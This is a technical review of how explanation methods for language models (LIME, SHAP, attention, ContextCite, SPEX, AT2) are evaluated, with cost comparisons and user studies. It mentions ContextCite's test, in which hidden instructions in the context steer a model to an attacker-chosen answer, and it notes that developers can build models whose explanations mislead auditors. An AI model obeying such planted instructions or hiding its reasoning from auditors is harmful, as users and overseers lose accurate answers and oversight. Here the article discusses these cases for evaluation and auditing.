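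These numbers warrant caution. Masking just five tokens, about 2% of an average IMDb review, lowered BERT's confidence by 43 points. In Eggen and colleagues' tests, masking 10% to 50% of a review according to SHAP lowered BERT's score by only about 0.30 on average. Differences in training and ranking could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

The tweet classification results are even harder to accept. Only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, so labeling every tweet "not hate" would be right 94.2% of the time. The best model's reported accuracy is lower, at 91.3%. With that accuracy and class balance, its macro F1 score (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) could be at most about 76%, but the paper reports 89.8%. Either the test set differed from the one described or some of the figures are wrong.

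The test also has no random baseline, and using absolute changes hides errors. For example, masking "film" raises the three-word model's output by 0.4, which would count as a success for attention.

Firmawan and Darnoto attribute the lower scores on tweets to slang and implicit meaning, but the cause may be simpler. A model trained mostly on harmless tweets may predict "not hate" even when every word is masked. Masking words would then hardly lower its confidence in that label, so even a faithful explanation could get a low score.

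Firmawan and Darnoto also aimed to test explanations under domain shift, which normally means using a model on a kind of text it was not trained on. Their deletion tests, though, used the kind of text each model had been trained on. They did compare the models on 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." They define consistency as the rank correlation between SHAP and attention, which gives one number for each model, but they report separate values for the two methods (0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention on BERT) without explaining what each was correlated with. The claim that SHAP is more stable across domains therefore has no clear support.

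### High marks for LIME without a deletion test

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) includes LIME, SHAP and attention in its comparison, which covers five models, from the small TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, on IMDb reviews and tweets. LIME had the best combined score in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and SHAP was slightly ahead in the tenth, BERT-base on the tweets. But none of the four measures used in that score involves removing the top-ranked words and checking how the model's output changes. The table shows the results for BERT-base on IMDb.

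| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings (higher is better) | 0.698 | 0.435 | 0.146 |
| Change in scores after a small edit (lower is better) | 0.0058 | 0.0387 | 0.0023 |
| Consistency between trained models (higher is better) | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.9999 |
| Difference between labels (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.669 | 0.117 |

Attention's near-perfect consistency is an artefact of the measure. The measure computes how far apart the attention weights of two copies of a model with different random seeds are on each text, then checks whether the explanations differ most on the same texts. When the explanation is attention, this amounts to correlating attention with itself.

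The test that measures how much the scores change after small edits also favours attention, because it averages the raw changes. Attention weights sum to 1, so in a text of 200 tokens the average weight is 0.005, and even a large relative change is a small raw change. The test would also give a perfect result to an explanation that gave every word the same score regardless of the text.

Mersha and colleagues measure the difference between labels by comparing the scores a method gives for one label with those it gives for another. Raw attention weights are the same for every label, so the difference for attention should be exactly zero, but the reported values range from 0.04 to 0.18.

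The combined scores also contain errors. Four of SHAP's five scores for IMDb are repeated for the tweets. The paper's formula is a simple average of the four measures, which gives 0.746 for TinyBERT on the tweets, but the paper prints 0.731. Where LIME leads, errors of this size wouldn't remove its lead, but a lead on these measures isn't evidence that LIME is more faithful than SHAP.

No deletion test in these studies includes LIME, SHAP and attention together. The evidence that SHAP is more faithful than raw attention is reasonably good, since the more careful study has a random baseline and covers three datasets. There is much less evidence about whether LIME or SHAP is more faithful on transformers.

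### Human highlights measure plausibility

Agreement with people contributed a quarter of LIME's combined score. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 texts per dataset. LIME's agreement with them reached 0.97 for DeBERTa-xlarge on IMDb, compared with 0.66 for SHAP and 0.07 for attention. The measure counts a word only if it has the same position in both rankings, so 0.97 means LIME reproduced the experts' order almost exactly, which would be remarkable for long reviews.

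Even if the figure is right, it measures how well the explanation matches the judgement of experts who didn't look inside the model. A faithful explanation of the classifier that relied on "Posting" to recognise atheists would get a low score, because experts wouldn't choose that word.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Interpretability Methods in Text Categorization Task*, Rogov and Loukachevitch replaced the experts with an automatic measure. They ran LIME, SHAP and last-layer attention on BERT classifiers and scored each method by how close in meaning its top words were to the category name. For a post about baseball, "catcher" scores better than "relieve". LIME came first on both datasets. They describe SHAP as much worse than the other two methods, but SHAP is ahead of attention in five of the six averages they report for this measure.

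The paper's stated aim is to produce explanations people can understand, and newsgroup metadata was removed so that the classifier couldn't learn from it. Under those conditions, the measure may be useful for choosing a readable display. It can't reveal a shortcut, because the words that make up a shortcut often have little to do with the category's name.

An explanation method that scores well on plausibility, meaning agreement with humans, may not score well on faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues found that models with high faithfulness scores did not necessarily agree well with human highlights, and vice versa. When Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on film reviews, SHAP was best on plausibility and DeepLIFT was best on faithfulness.

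### Masked text is unlike training text

Deletion tests can mislead because they use text unlike what the model was trained on. When half the words in a review are masked, a sentiment classifier's output may change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing. Hase and colleagues made this objection in 2021. It also applies to LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from the same kind of text.

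The choice of mask can affect the result. If the mask token in the three-word model had a value of −3 instead of 0, masking "film" would lower the output from 0.6 to 0.5, and attention's comprehensiveness would rise from −0.4 to +0.1. "Film" would seem to support the favourable verdict only because the mask itself counts against that verdict.

Random masking helps measure this effect. In Eggen and colleagues' tests on IMDb, it lowered BERT's score by about 0.07 on average, compared with about 0.30 for SHAP. This suggests that unfamiliar text alone doesn't account for most of SHAP's result. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because an explanation method might produce particular gaps that disrupt the model's predictions and that random masking would rarely produce.

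Sufficiency tests are more exposed to the problem because they often remove most of the text. Atanasova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feng and colleagues in which models stayed confident after most of the input words were removed, even when the remaining words made no sense to people. A good sufficiency score can therefore reflect how the model behaves on fragments.

One remedy is to remove only part of each token. Dhaini and colleagues consider complete removal inaccurate and use soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly drop some of the numbers in each token's vector. Tokens with higher attribution scores lose more of their numbers under soft comprehensiveness and keep more under soft sufficiency. This avoids choosing *k*, but the altered vectors are still unlike the training data. The result also depends on how one rescales the scores, because their sizes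 now matter as well as their order.

As another remedy, Hase and colleagues proposed training the model on some examples with random words masked and the labels unchanged, so that it learns to handle gaps before the deletion test. This works best when developers plan it from the start. If they retrain an existing model, the test results apply to the new model, which may rely on different words from the one already in use. Heavy masking also teaches the model false associations, because a review that has lost all its opinions is still labelled "favourable".

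A check that needs less compute is to repeat the test with two or three replacements, such as the mask token, deletion and a common neutral word. If the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement, the result depends more on the replacement than on how faithful the explanations are.

### Tests that resemble the methods

LIME and SHAP estimate which words matter by removing words, and a deletion test scores their explanations the same way. For *k* = 1, ranking words by their leave-one-out scores gives the highest possible comprehensiveness by definition. For larger *k*, searching every set of *k* words for the one whose removal lowers the predicted probability most would also give the highest score, but it would reveal nothing about how the model combines the words.

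Eggen and colleagues expected the methods that use the full model to do best. The test is fair if a user wants to know which words the output depends on, because those methods measure that dependence directly. But the result does not support the claim that SHAP is more faithful in general, including to the steps inside the model.

Other tests can favour other methods in the same way. Soft comprehensiveness, for example, moves each token towards zero, and DeepLIFT often uses a vector of zeros as its reference input. This may have helped DeepLIFT come first in Dhaini and colleagues' comparison. The IMDb result for gradient-weighted attention is more persuasive in this respect, because that method does well on comprehensiveness even though it doesn't remove words to compute its scores.

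Eggen and colleagues, who defend attention, argue instead that output-based tests miss many of the relations between tokens that attention weights describe, because those relations never change the output. They know of no widely accepted measure of how well an explanation reflects a model's internal workings. They considered randomising the weights but, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, rejected the idea because a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters.

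This supports using attention to describe how information moves, but not to list the reasons for a prediction, because those reasons have to relate to the output. Adding gradients improves the scores greatly, which suggests that raw attention scores low partly because it isn't linked to the output.

### Planting a shortcut with a known answer

A test can avoid most of these problems if the tester already knows which word the model relies on. One way to arrange this is to plant a shortcut in the training data.

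1. Insert an invented word, such as "zorp", into some of the training reviews, both good and bad, and label all of those reviews favourable.
2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Insert "zorp" into new reviews that are clearly negative. If the model calls nearly all of them favourable, it relies on the planted word.
4. Explain those predictions with each method and count how often "zorp" ranks first.

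The third step is essential because, if the model ignored "zorp", a method that ranked it low would be right. Once the model has passed this check, the count requires no masked text and gives no advantage to methods that resemble the test. Human highlights would fail this test because no reader would mark "zorp" as a reason to like a film.

Mardaoui and Garreau's restaurant example used the same principle, since they wrote the model's rule themselves. Planting a shortcut applies this principle to a real transformer, which learns its rules in training.

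A method can find a single odd word and still fail on the subtler patterns in ordinary language, so testers should also plant harder shortcuts, such as a pair of words that matters only in a certain order. Dhaini and colleagues similarly say that XAI-Bench, a benchmark built on synthetic data, may not fully capture real text. The test also requires training a new model. It can show that a method works on a certain type of model, but not that the method's explanation of a particular loan decision is correct.

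A planted shortcut can test whether a method finds the decisive word, but not whether it scores every other word correctly. This limit applies even to the three-word model, whose workings are fully visible. "Charming" should clearly rank above "film", but knowing how the model works doesn't settle the correct score for "film", because attention times value, SHAP and LIME measure different things and each correctly gives it a different score.

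All these tests also assume that nobody designed the model to make its explanations misleading. Developers can do this with both LIME and SHAP, so an auditor who doesn't trust a model's developer needs evidence beyond the explanations.

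## Which methods work on which models

An explanation method is useful only if the user can supply what it requires. A bank that trained its own credit model can read every number inside it, while someone who queries a commercial chatbot may see only the answer. Computing time also limits the choice, because LIME and SHAP run the model thousands of times, while reading attention weights takes one run. In the table, a forward pass is one ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass is the extra step that computes gradients or relevance.

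| Method | What it needs | Computation for one explanation | Models it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Output scores | 5,000 runs by default | Any |
| KernelSHAP | Output scores | 2,048 runs plus two per feature by default | Any; exact with few features |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | No perturbed inputs | Tree ensembles |
| Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per sampled point | Neural networks |
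| Relevance propagation | Weights, and a rule for each type of layer | One forward and one backward pass | Neural networks with suitable rules |
| Raw attention, rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass | Transformers |
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Transformers |

### Trees, tabular networks and images

Tree SHAP is the natural choice for a tree ensemble because it computes its scores from the branches without sampling. Gradient methods don't work on tree ensembles because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, a slightly higher income usually leaves an applicant on the same branch of every tree, so the model's output doesn't change.

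An ordinary network for tabular data has gradients but no attention layers. KernelSHAP is often practical for these networks because they have few inputs, such as the seven features describing each defendant in Krishna and colleagues' study.

Some language models have few or no attention layers. State-space models, for example, carry information forward in a running memory. Bakish and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that extend explanation methods to these models, one by deriving attention-like weights and the other by adapting relevance propagation. If a model mixes attention and state-space layers, rollout over the attention layers misses the information that the state-space layers pass between tokens. LIME and SHAP work on all these models without changes.

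A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens, so every method in the table except Tree SHAP can explain it. Bakish and colleagues tested their relevance method, PA-LRP, on three sizes of the image classifier DeiT. They masked patches from the least relevant to the most relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. On the smallest model, PA-LRP scored 50.1 and AttnLRP scored 43.8. When they masked the most relevant patches first, where a lower score is better, AttnLRP did better on that model, scoring 2.8 to PA-LRP's 3.6.

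The gains on language models were smaller. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, trained on film reviews, the main score rose from 0.779 to 0.796. On a smaller Llama model, the full method reduced a second error measure by 39%. The 51% reduction that the paper claims comes from a variant that scores only the tokens' positions. All these comparisons are between relevance methods, so they don't show whether PA-LRP beats LIME or SHAP.

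### One forward pass against 1,000 perturbations

If a report has 10,000 tokens, or about 400 sentences, and one forward pass over it takes one second, reading the attention weights also takes about one second. A relevance method adds a backward pass, which might take two to four seconds. LIME with 1,000 perturbations takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. For 1,000 such reports, attention would take about 17 minutes and LIME more than 11 days.

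If a provider charges $3 per million input tokens, one run costs 3 cents and 1,000 runs cost $30. Deleting text instead of masking it shortens the inputs, so if each perturbation keeps half the report, the cost falls by about half. The runs are independent, so running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

A thousand perturbations are also too few to score individual words. The report has about 7,500 words, and a linear surrogate needs a coefficient for each, so it would have far more unknowns than observations. A thousand perturbations are enough to score the report's 400 sentences, which is one reason explanations of long inputs usually score sentences or passages.

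### Speed and quality on small classifiers

Mihaila measured how many texts per second each method could explain on the same hardware, using BERT classifiers. The table gives these speeds in seconds per text and shows how closely each method matched human highlights on the SST-2 film-review sentences. ExpNet is Mihaila's small network trained on human highlights.

| Method | Seconds per text | Match with human highlights (F1) |
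|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.05 | 0.327 |
| Rollout | 0.07 | 0.133 |
| ExpNet | 0.07 | 0.398 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.339 |
| SHAP | 0.94 | 0.330 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.1 | 0.287 |
| LIME | 8.3 | 0.347 |
| Random highlights | – | 0.258 |

LIME took 160 times as long as raw attention and gave a slightly better match. SHAP was nine times as fast as LIME, probably because it ran the model fewer times, so which of the two is faster depends on the settings.

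ExpNet's lead is less convincing on the grammar task, where random highlights scored 0.387, better than all 12 established methods. This seems to be because Mihaila had each established method highlight 15 words, the average in the training data. Several of them found every word people had marked, but added nearly four wrong words for each right one. ExpNet uses a cutoff instead, so it can highlight fewer words. When Mihaila compared the rankings without a cutoff, ExpNet came first only on SST-2, and some gradient methods ranked words slightly better on the other two tasks.

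*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, attention rollout and KernelSHAP on DistilBERT, using SST-2. Integrated Gradients gave the most stable and intuitive explanations, with high scores for words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout was fast but often emphasised punctuation and the classification token. KernelSHAP's scores changed with the input format and the background data.

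Kancharla's judgements are impressions from looking at the explanations, not measurements. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to plausibility. Integrated Gradients also has a built-in advantage on stability because it uses no random sampling, so it gives the same scores each time for the same text and settings. In Mihaila's evaluation, rollout also performed poorly, doing worse than random on SST-2, but Integrated Gradients ranked behind both LIME and SHAP. The two evaluations used different models, so neither settles which method gives the most readable explanations of such sentences.

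### Choosing a number for a generated answer

A classifier returns a score for each label, but a generative model returns a sequence of tokens, so the user has to choose a number to explain. The usual choice is the log-probability of the answer the model gave. The user then removes parts of the input and recomputes the log-probability of that same answer.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36. Suppose removing one sentence from the source document lowers the second token's probability to 0.05, and therefore the answer's to 0.036. The answer's log-probability falls by ln(0.36/0.036) ≈ 2.3, which is that sentence's leave-one-out score.

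Scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass because the model can process all its tokens at once, whereas generating a new answer takes a forward pass for every token.

The user can also explain one statement within a longer answer by keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. The score then measures how much a source affects the statement given that earlier text. If an answer gives a figure in its first sentence and repeats it in the third, the model can copy the figure from the first sentence even after the user removes the source. The source may then get a score near zero for the third sentence, although the figure came from it.

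### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's basic idea to generated answers. It scores the sentences of the context, the material that the user supplies with a question.

1. Keep each sentence of the context with a probability of one half and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer with the shortened context.
3. Convert it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
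4. Repeat, then fit a linear surrogate with the lasso, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

In one example, ContextCite needed only 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't find 98 coefficients from 32 observations, but the lasso can succeed if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two, and found that even long contexts usually had few such sentences. The example had two, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

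The ContextCite paper tested its method on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each and two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the top one, three or five sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. Another removed random sets of sentences and checked whether each method's scores predicted which removals would lower the log-probability most. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and attention averaged over all heads. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it may work well on one model and not on another.

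Both tests remove sentences, as ContextCite does, so they favour it. In a third experiment, the correct answer was known because Cohen-Wang and colleagues had hidden instructions in the context to make the model give a response chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. Hiding an instruction is similar to planting a shortcut in a classifier, but it needs no retraining.

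Unlike an ordinary citation, a high ContextCite score doesn't mean that the text supports the claim. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence should get a high score because it caused the statement.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores by using a smaller proxy model. In one version, the proxy discards sentences that seem unimportant, so the large model has to test only the rest. A smaller proxy saves more time but makes the scores less accurate, since it may rely on different sentences than the large model does.

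### TokenSHAP

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which some services don't provide. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses only generated text. It removes tokens from the prompt, has the model write a new answer each time, and measures its similarity to the original answer by the words the two share. A token's score is the average similarity with the token present minus the average without it.

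This calculation weights every combination of tokens equally, so it produces Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory, rather than the Shapley values the method's name suggests. For the outputs of the three-word review, it gives −0.34 for "film", −1.19 for "dull" and +1.99 for "charming". These add up to 0.46, while the Shapley values add up to 0.6.

The published algorithm also takes the smaller of two sample sizes where it presumably should take the larger. As printed, it would only test removing one token at a time.

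Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer has changed. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share four words, so their cosine similarity based on plain word counts is 4/√20 = 0.89. TokenSHAP gives rarer words more weight, which would change the figure somewhat. Removing a word from the prompt could therefore reverse the answer but barely lower the similarity. If the model samples its answers at random, two runs on the same prompt will differ, which adds noise to the scores.

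Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP gave them low scores. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when they asked a language model to judge the words' importance, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's result could be noise. The test also assumes that the inserted words had no effect, although a strange word might well change the answer. The test doesn't compare TokenSHAP with LIME or any other perturbation method.

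### SPEX and ProxySPEX

ContextCite and TokenSHAP give one score per unit, so they can't show that two units matter only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately, as if each were praise. SPEX looks for groups of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

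Its surrogate has one term for each important group of units. The term adds a fixed amount if an even number of those units is present and subtracts it if the number is odd. Suppose a model returns +1 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1 when only one is present. Both words have a Shapley value of 0, but a single term of size 1 for the pair reproduces all four outputs.

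Finding the right groups is difficult because 100 units can form about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each important group leaves a pattern in the outputs, which SPEX decodes to identify the group. This works for inputs of up to about 1,000 units but can fail if many groups matter.

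Kang and colleagues measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 random perturbations per text. On long inputs, SPEX improved on single-unit methods by up to 20%. SHAP's R² was sometimes negative, meaning it predicted worse than always guessing the average. Random perturbations keep about half the units, and KernelSHAP gives such cases the least weight, so this result doesn't show that SHAP computed the wrong Shapley values.

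Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction involving both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. Describing the same situation with another vehicle could test this.

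SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that large groups rarely matter unless smaller groups within them also do. If three words have an important joint effect, some pairs among them usually do too. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of boosted trees to the outputs for random masks, then extracts the interactions from them. About 200 terms were enough to match the full ensemble's accuracy.

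Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso surrogate on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better, and the lasso stopped improving as the number of runs grew. SPEX did worse than the lasso on most of these tasks because it didn't have enough runs.

The saving in model runs is large only compared with SPEX. These tests used two to eight times *n* log₂ *n* masks, where *n* is the number of units. That is 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 sentences and 9,200 to 37,000 for a review of 512 words. A user who can run the model only 32 times has to use a surrogate without interactions.

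### Learning which attention heads to use

Average attention may have failed on Phi-3-mini because useful heads were mixed with useless ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give an example from a report on an American football match. A model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave large weights to the three distances in the text, while others attended to apparently unrelated passages. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

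score of a sentence = sum over all heads of (θ × the sentence's attention weight)

Each head has its own coefficient θ, which is the same for every text. The sentence's attention weight is the sum of the weights on its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples and adjusts θ until the scores predict how the answer's probability changes.

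Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but explaining a new answer takes less than half of one. ContextCite with 32 runs per explanation needs no training, so AT2 uses less compute in total only after about 2,000 explanations. AT2 has to learn new coefficients for each model.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each dataset. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention, and did about as well as a surrogate fitted separately to each text using many model runs. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself, so the useful heads seem to be much the same across these tasks.

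Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effect of removing text, but simply averaging them across heads can hide it. AT2 and ExpNet both learn how to combine the heads. AT2 learns from the model's own outputs, while ExpNet learns from human highlights, so only AT2 is trained for faithfulness as measured by removing text.

| Method | What it needs | Computation for one explanation |
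|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | 32 to 256 runs in the tests |
| SPEX | Probability of a fixed answer | About 20,000 runs for 100 units |
| ProxySPEX | Probability of a fixed answer | About 2,000 runs for 100 units |
| TokenSHAP | Generated text only | At least one new answer per unit |
| AT2 | Attention weights or the vectors behind them | Less than half a forward pass, after training |

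The open language models in these tests have at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models of 2026.

### Hidden probabilities, missing weights and long reasoning

A commercial service usually exposes neither the model's weights nor its attention, which rules out AT2, rollout and every gradient method. Some services return token probabilities, but they may do so only for tokens the model has just written. That is enough to explain a one-word answer such as "true", as in the trolley example, but ContextCite needs the probability of an existing answer under a changed context. If the service can't provide that, the user can only compare generated texts, as TokenSHAP does.

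Attention weights can be unavailable even to people who run an open model themselves, because fast attention software such as FlashAttention computes them in small blocks and never stores the full matrices. For a 10,000-token text, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 matrices with 100 million entries each, which would take up about 205 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. An explanation needs only the rows for the answer, which take up about 2 gigabytes for a 100-token answer. AT2 recomputes the weights it needs from the stored token vectors, and even with this step it took less than half the time of a forward pass.

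Models that reason before they answer are harder to explain, because the answer depends on the generated reasoning as well as the prompt. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and scored sentences in both the prompt and the reasoning. AT2 again did about as well as surrogates fitted to each text.

These scores measure how the input affects the final answer when the model's reasoning is held fixed. Suppose the model reads a match report, writes "the field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards" in its reasoning, and answers "21 yards". Deleting the sentence that gives those distances from the report hardly changes the answer's probability, because the reasoning still contains the number. That sentence therefore gets a score near zero, even though the model got the number from it.

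To measure the report's full effect, the user has to let the model reason again after each deletion. If the reasoning runs to 2,000 tokens, 32 perturbations require 64,000 new tokens, and each perturbation may need several runs because the reasoning can also change by chance. Working backwards in two steps takes less compute. The user first finds the reasoning sentence that mattered most to the answer, then explains that sentence in terms of the report, using the sentence's log-probability as the number to explain. This follows only one path from the report to the answer and could miss others. It also requires access to the full reasoning. If a provider shows only a summary, the user has to change the prompt and compare the final answers instead.

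## Who the explanations are for

Developers, doctors and rejected loan applicants ask different questions about a model, and an explanation that helps one of them can mislead another. For the three-word review, LIME's signed scores show which words supported the positive prediction and which counted against it, but they don't add up to the model's output. KernelSHAP's scores do add up to the output, but they don't show how it would change if someone masked one word. An attention heatmap shades "film" darkest, and most readers would take that word as the reason for the prediction.

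| Reader | Question | What helps | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model use a faulty cue? | Signed scores for a varied set of outputs | Whether a reasonable-looking cue is sound |
| Researcher | How does information move inside the model? | Attention weights, one head at a time | Which words the output depends on |
| Professional | Should I accept this output? | Signed scores or a heatmap that exposes an irrelevant cue | Whether the output is right |
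| Person affected | Why did I get this result? | Contributions that sum to the gap from a stated comparison | What change would alter the result |
| Auditor | Does the model use forbidden information? | Signed scores, as a lead to follow | Whether the model is free of it |

Only the researcher's question is about attention itself, and LIME and SHAP can't answer it.

### Developers looking for a faulty cue

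Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three experiments. The first used two classifiers that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the original posts, including words such as "Posting", and the other on a cleaned version. The classifier trained on the original posts scored higher on held-back posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on separately collected web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw up to six documents with up to six important words for each classifier, then said which classifier would do better in the real world.

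The participants, 100 in each condition, were good at picking the better classifier. They did best with LIME's words, but also did well with words from a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of words. They also did much better when the documents they saw were chosen to cover many important words than when the documents were chosen at random.

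In the second experiment, other workers marked words that the worse classifier shouldn't use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. Accuracy on the web pages improved. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes in total, and the workers needed no knowledge of machine learning.

For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photos had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so it learned to call any animal on a snowy background a wolf. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw its predictions for ten photos. It had misclassified two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations.

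| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have made some students suspicious. All three experiments also relied on cues that people can recognise as irrelevant once they see them, such as snow in a photo of a wolf.

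Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted less obvious faults in US census data used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, so that the model would link that age with a high income. Eleven data scientists at a technology company then explored a model and its explanations. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which is simple enough for a plot to show each feature's effect directly.

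Only four of the eleven participants noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three categories of federal employee were the same category under different names. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One user of the additive model saw the peak at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, all of whom had access to a tutorial and about half of whom saw SHAP plots. When asked what the score axis represented in an explanation of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% did so partly. The 54.6% who didn't understand it often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. These figures combine the users of both tools, but SHAP users probably did no better than average, since they answered fewer factual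 questions about the plots correctly and reported a higher mental load than users of the other tool.

Part of the difficulty is the unit, since the axis in the study was labeled only "Shap value". SHAP values for a classifier are often in log-odds, where a value of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 20% to 33%, but one of 90% only to 95%.

Kaur and colleagues showed some participants plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants gave a favourable deployment rating, and those with more machine-learning experience gave lower ones. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the plots made people more willing to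 deploy the model. It does show that data scientists can feel confident about a plot without knowing what its numbers mean.

### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand why a model produces its outputs should be able to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME and four other methods help people do this, but did not test SHAP or attention. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

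In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other test, they saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the data so that the students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

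| Data | Average accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film-review sentences | 62.7% | +1.0 points | −8.6 to +10.6 |

LIME helped with the census records and had no clear effect on text, although the interval for text includes a useful gain. The census result is less certain than it looks because it is one of ten comparisons, covering five methods on two kinds of data. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%.

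A list of signed scores can fail to show how a model will respond to an edit. In one example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". LIME's explanation of the original sentence included all three replaced words, but each had a score smaller than 0.04, while the constant was 0.91, so a reader would not predict the reversal from those scores.

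The students also rated how well the explanations showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, even though it barely helped on text. In the test with edited inputs, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On text, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

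### Clinicians deciding whether to accept an output

Many clinical studies evaluate explanations only by asking clinicians for their opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased trust in the model's prediction about a heartbeat. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patient cases with several kinds of explanation. They gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP plot that ranks features over a whole data set. A doctor can't use that plot to decide whether to accept the prediction for a particular patient. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted the AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations than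 when it gave none.

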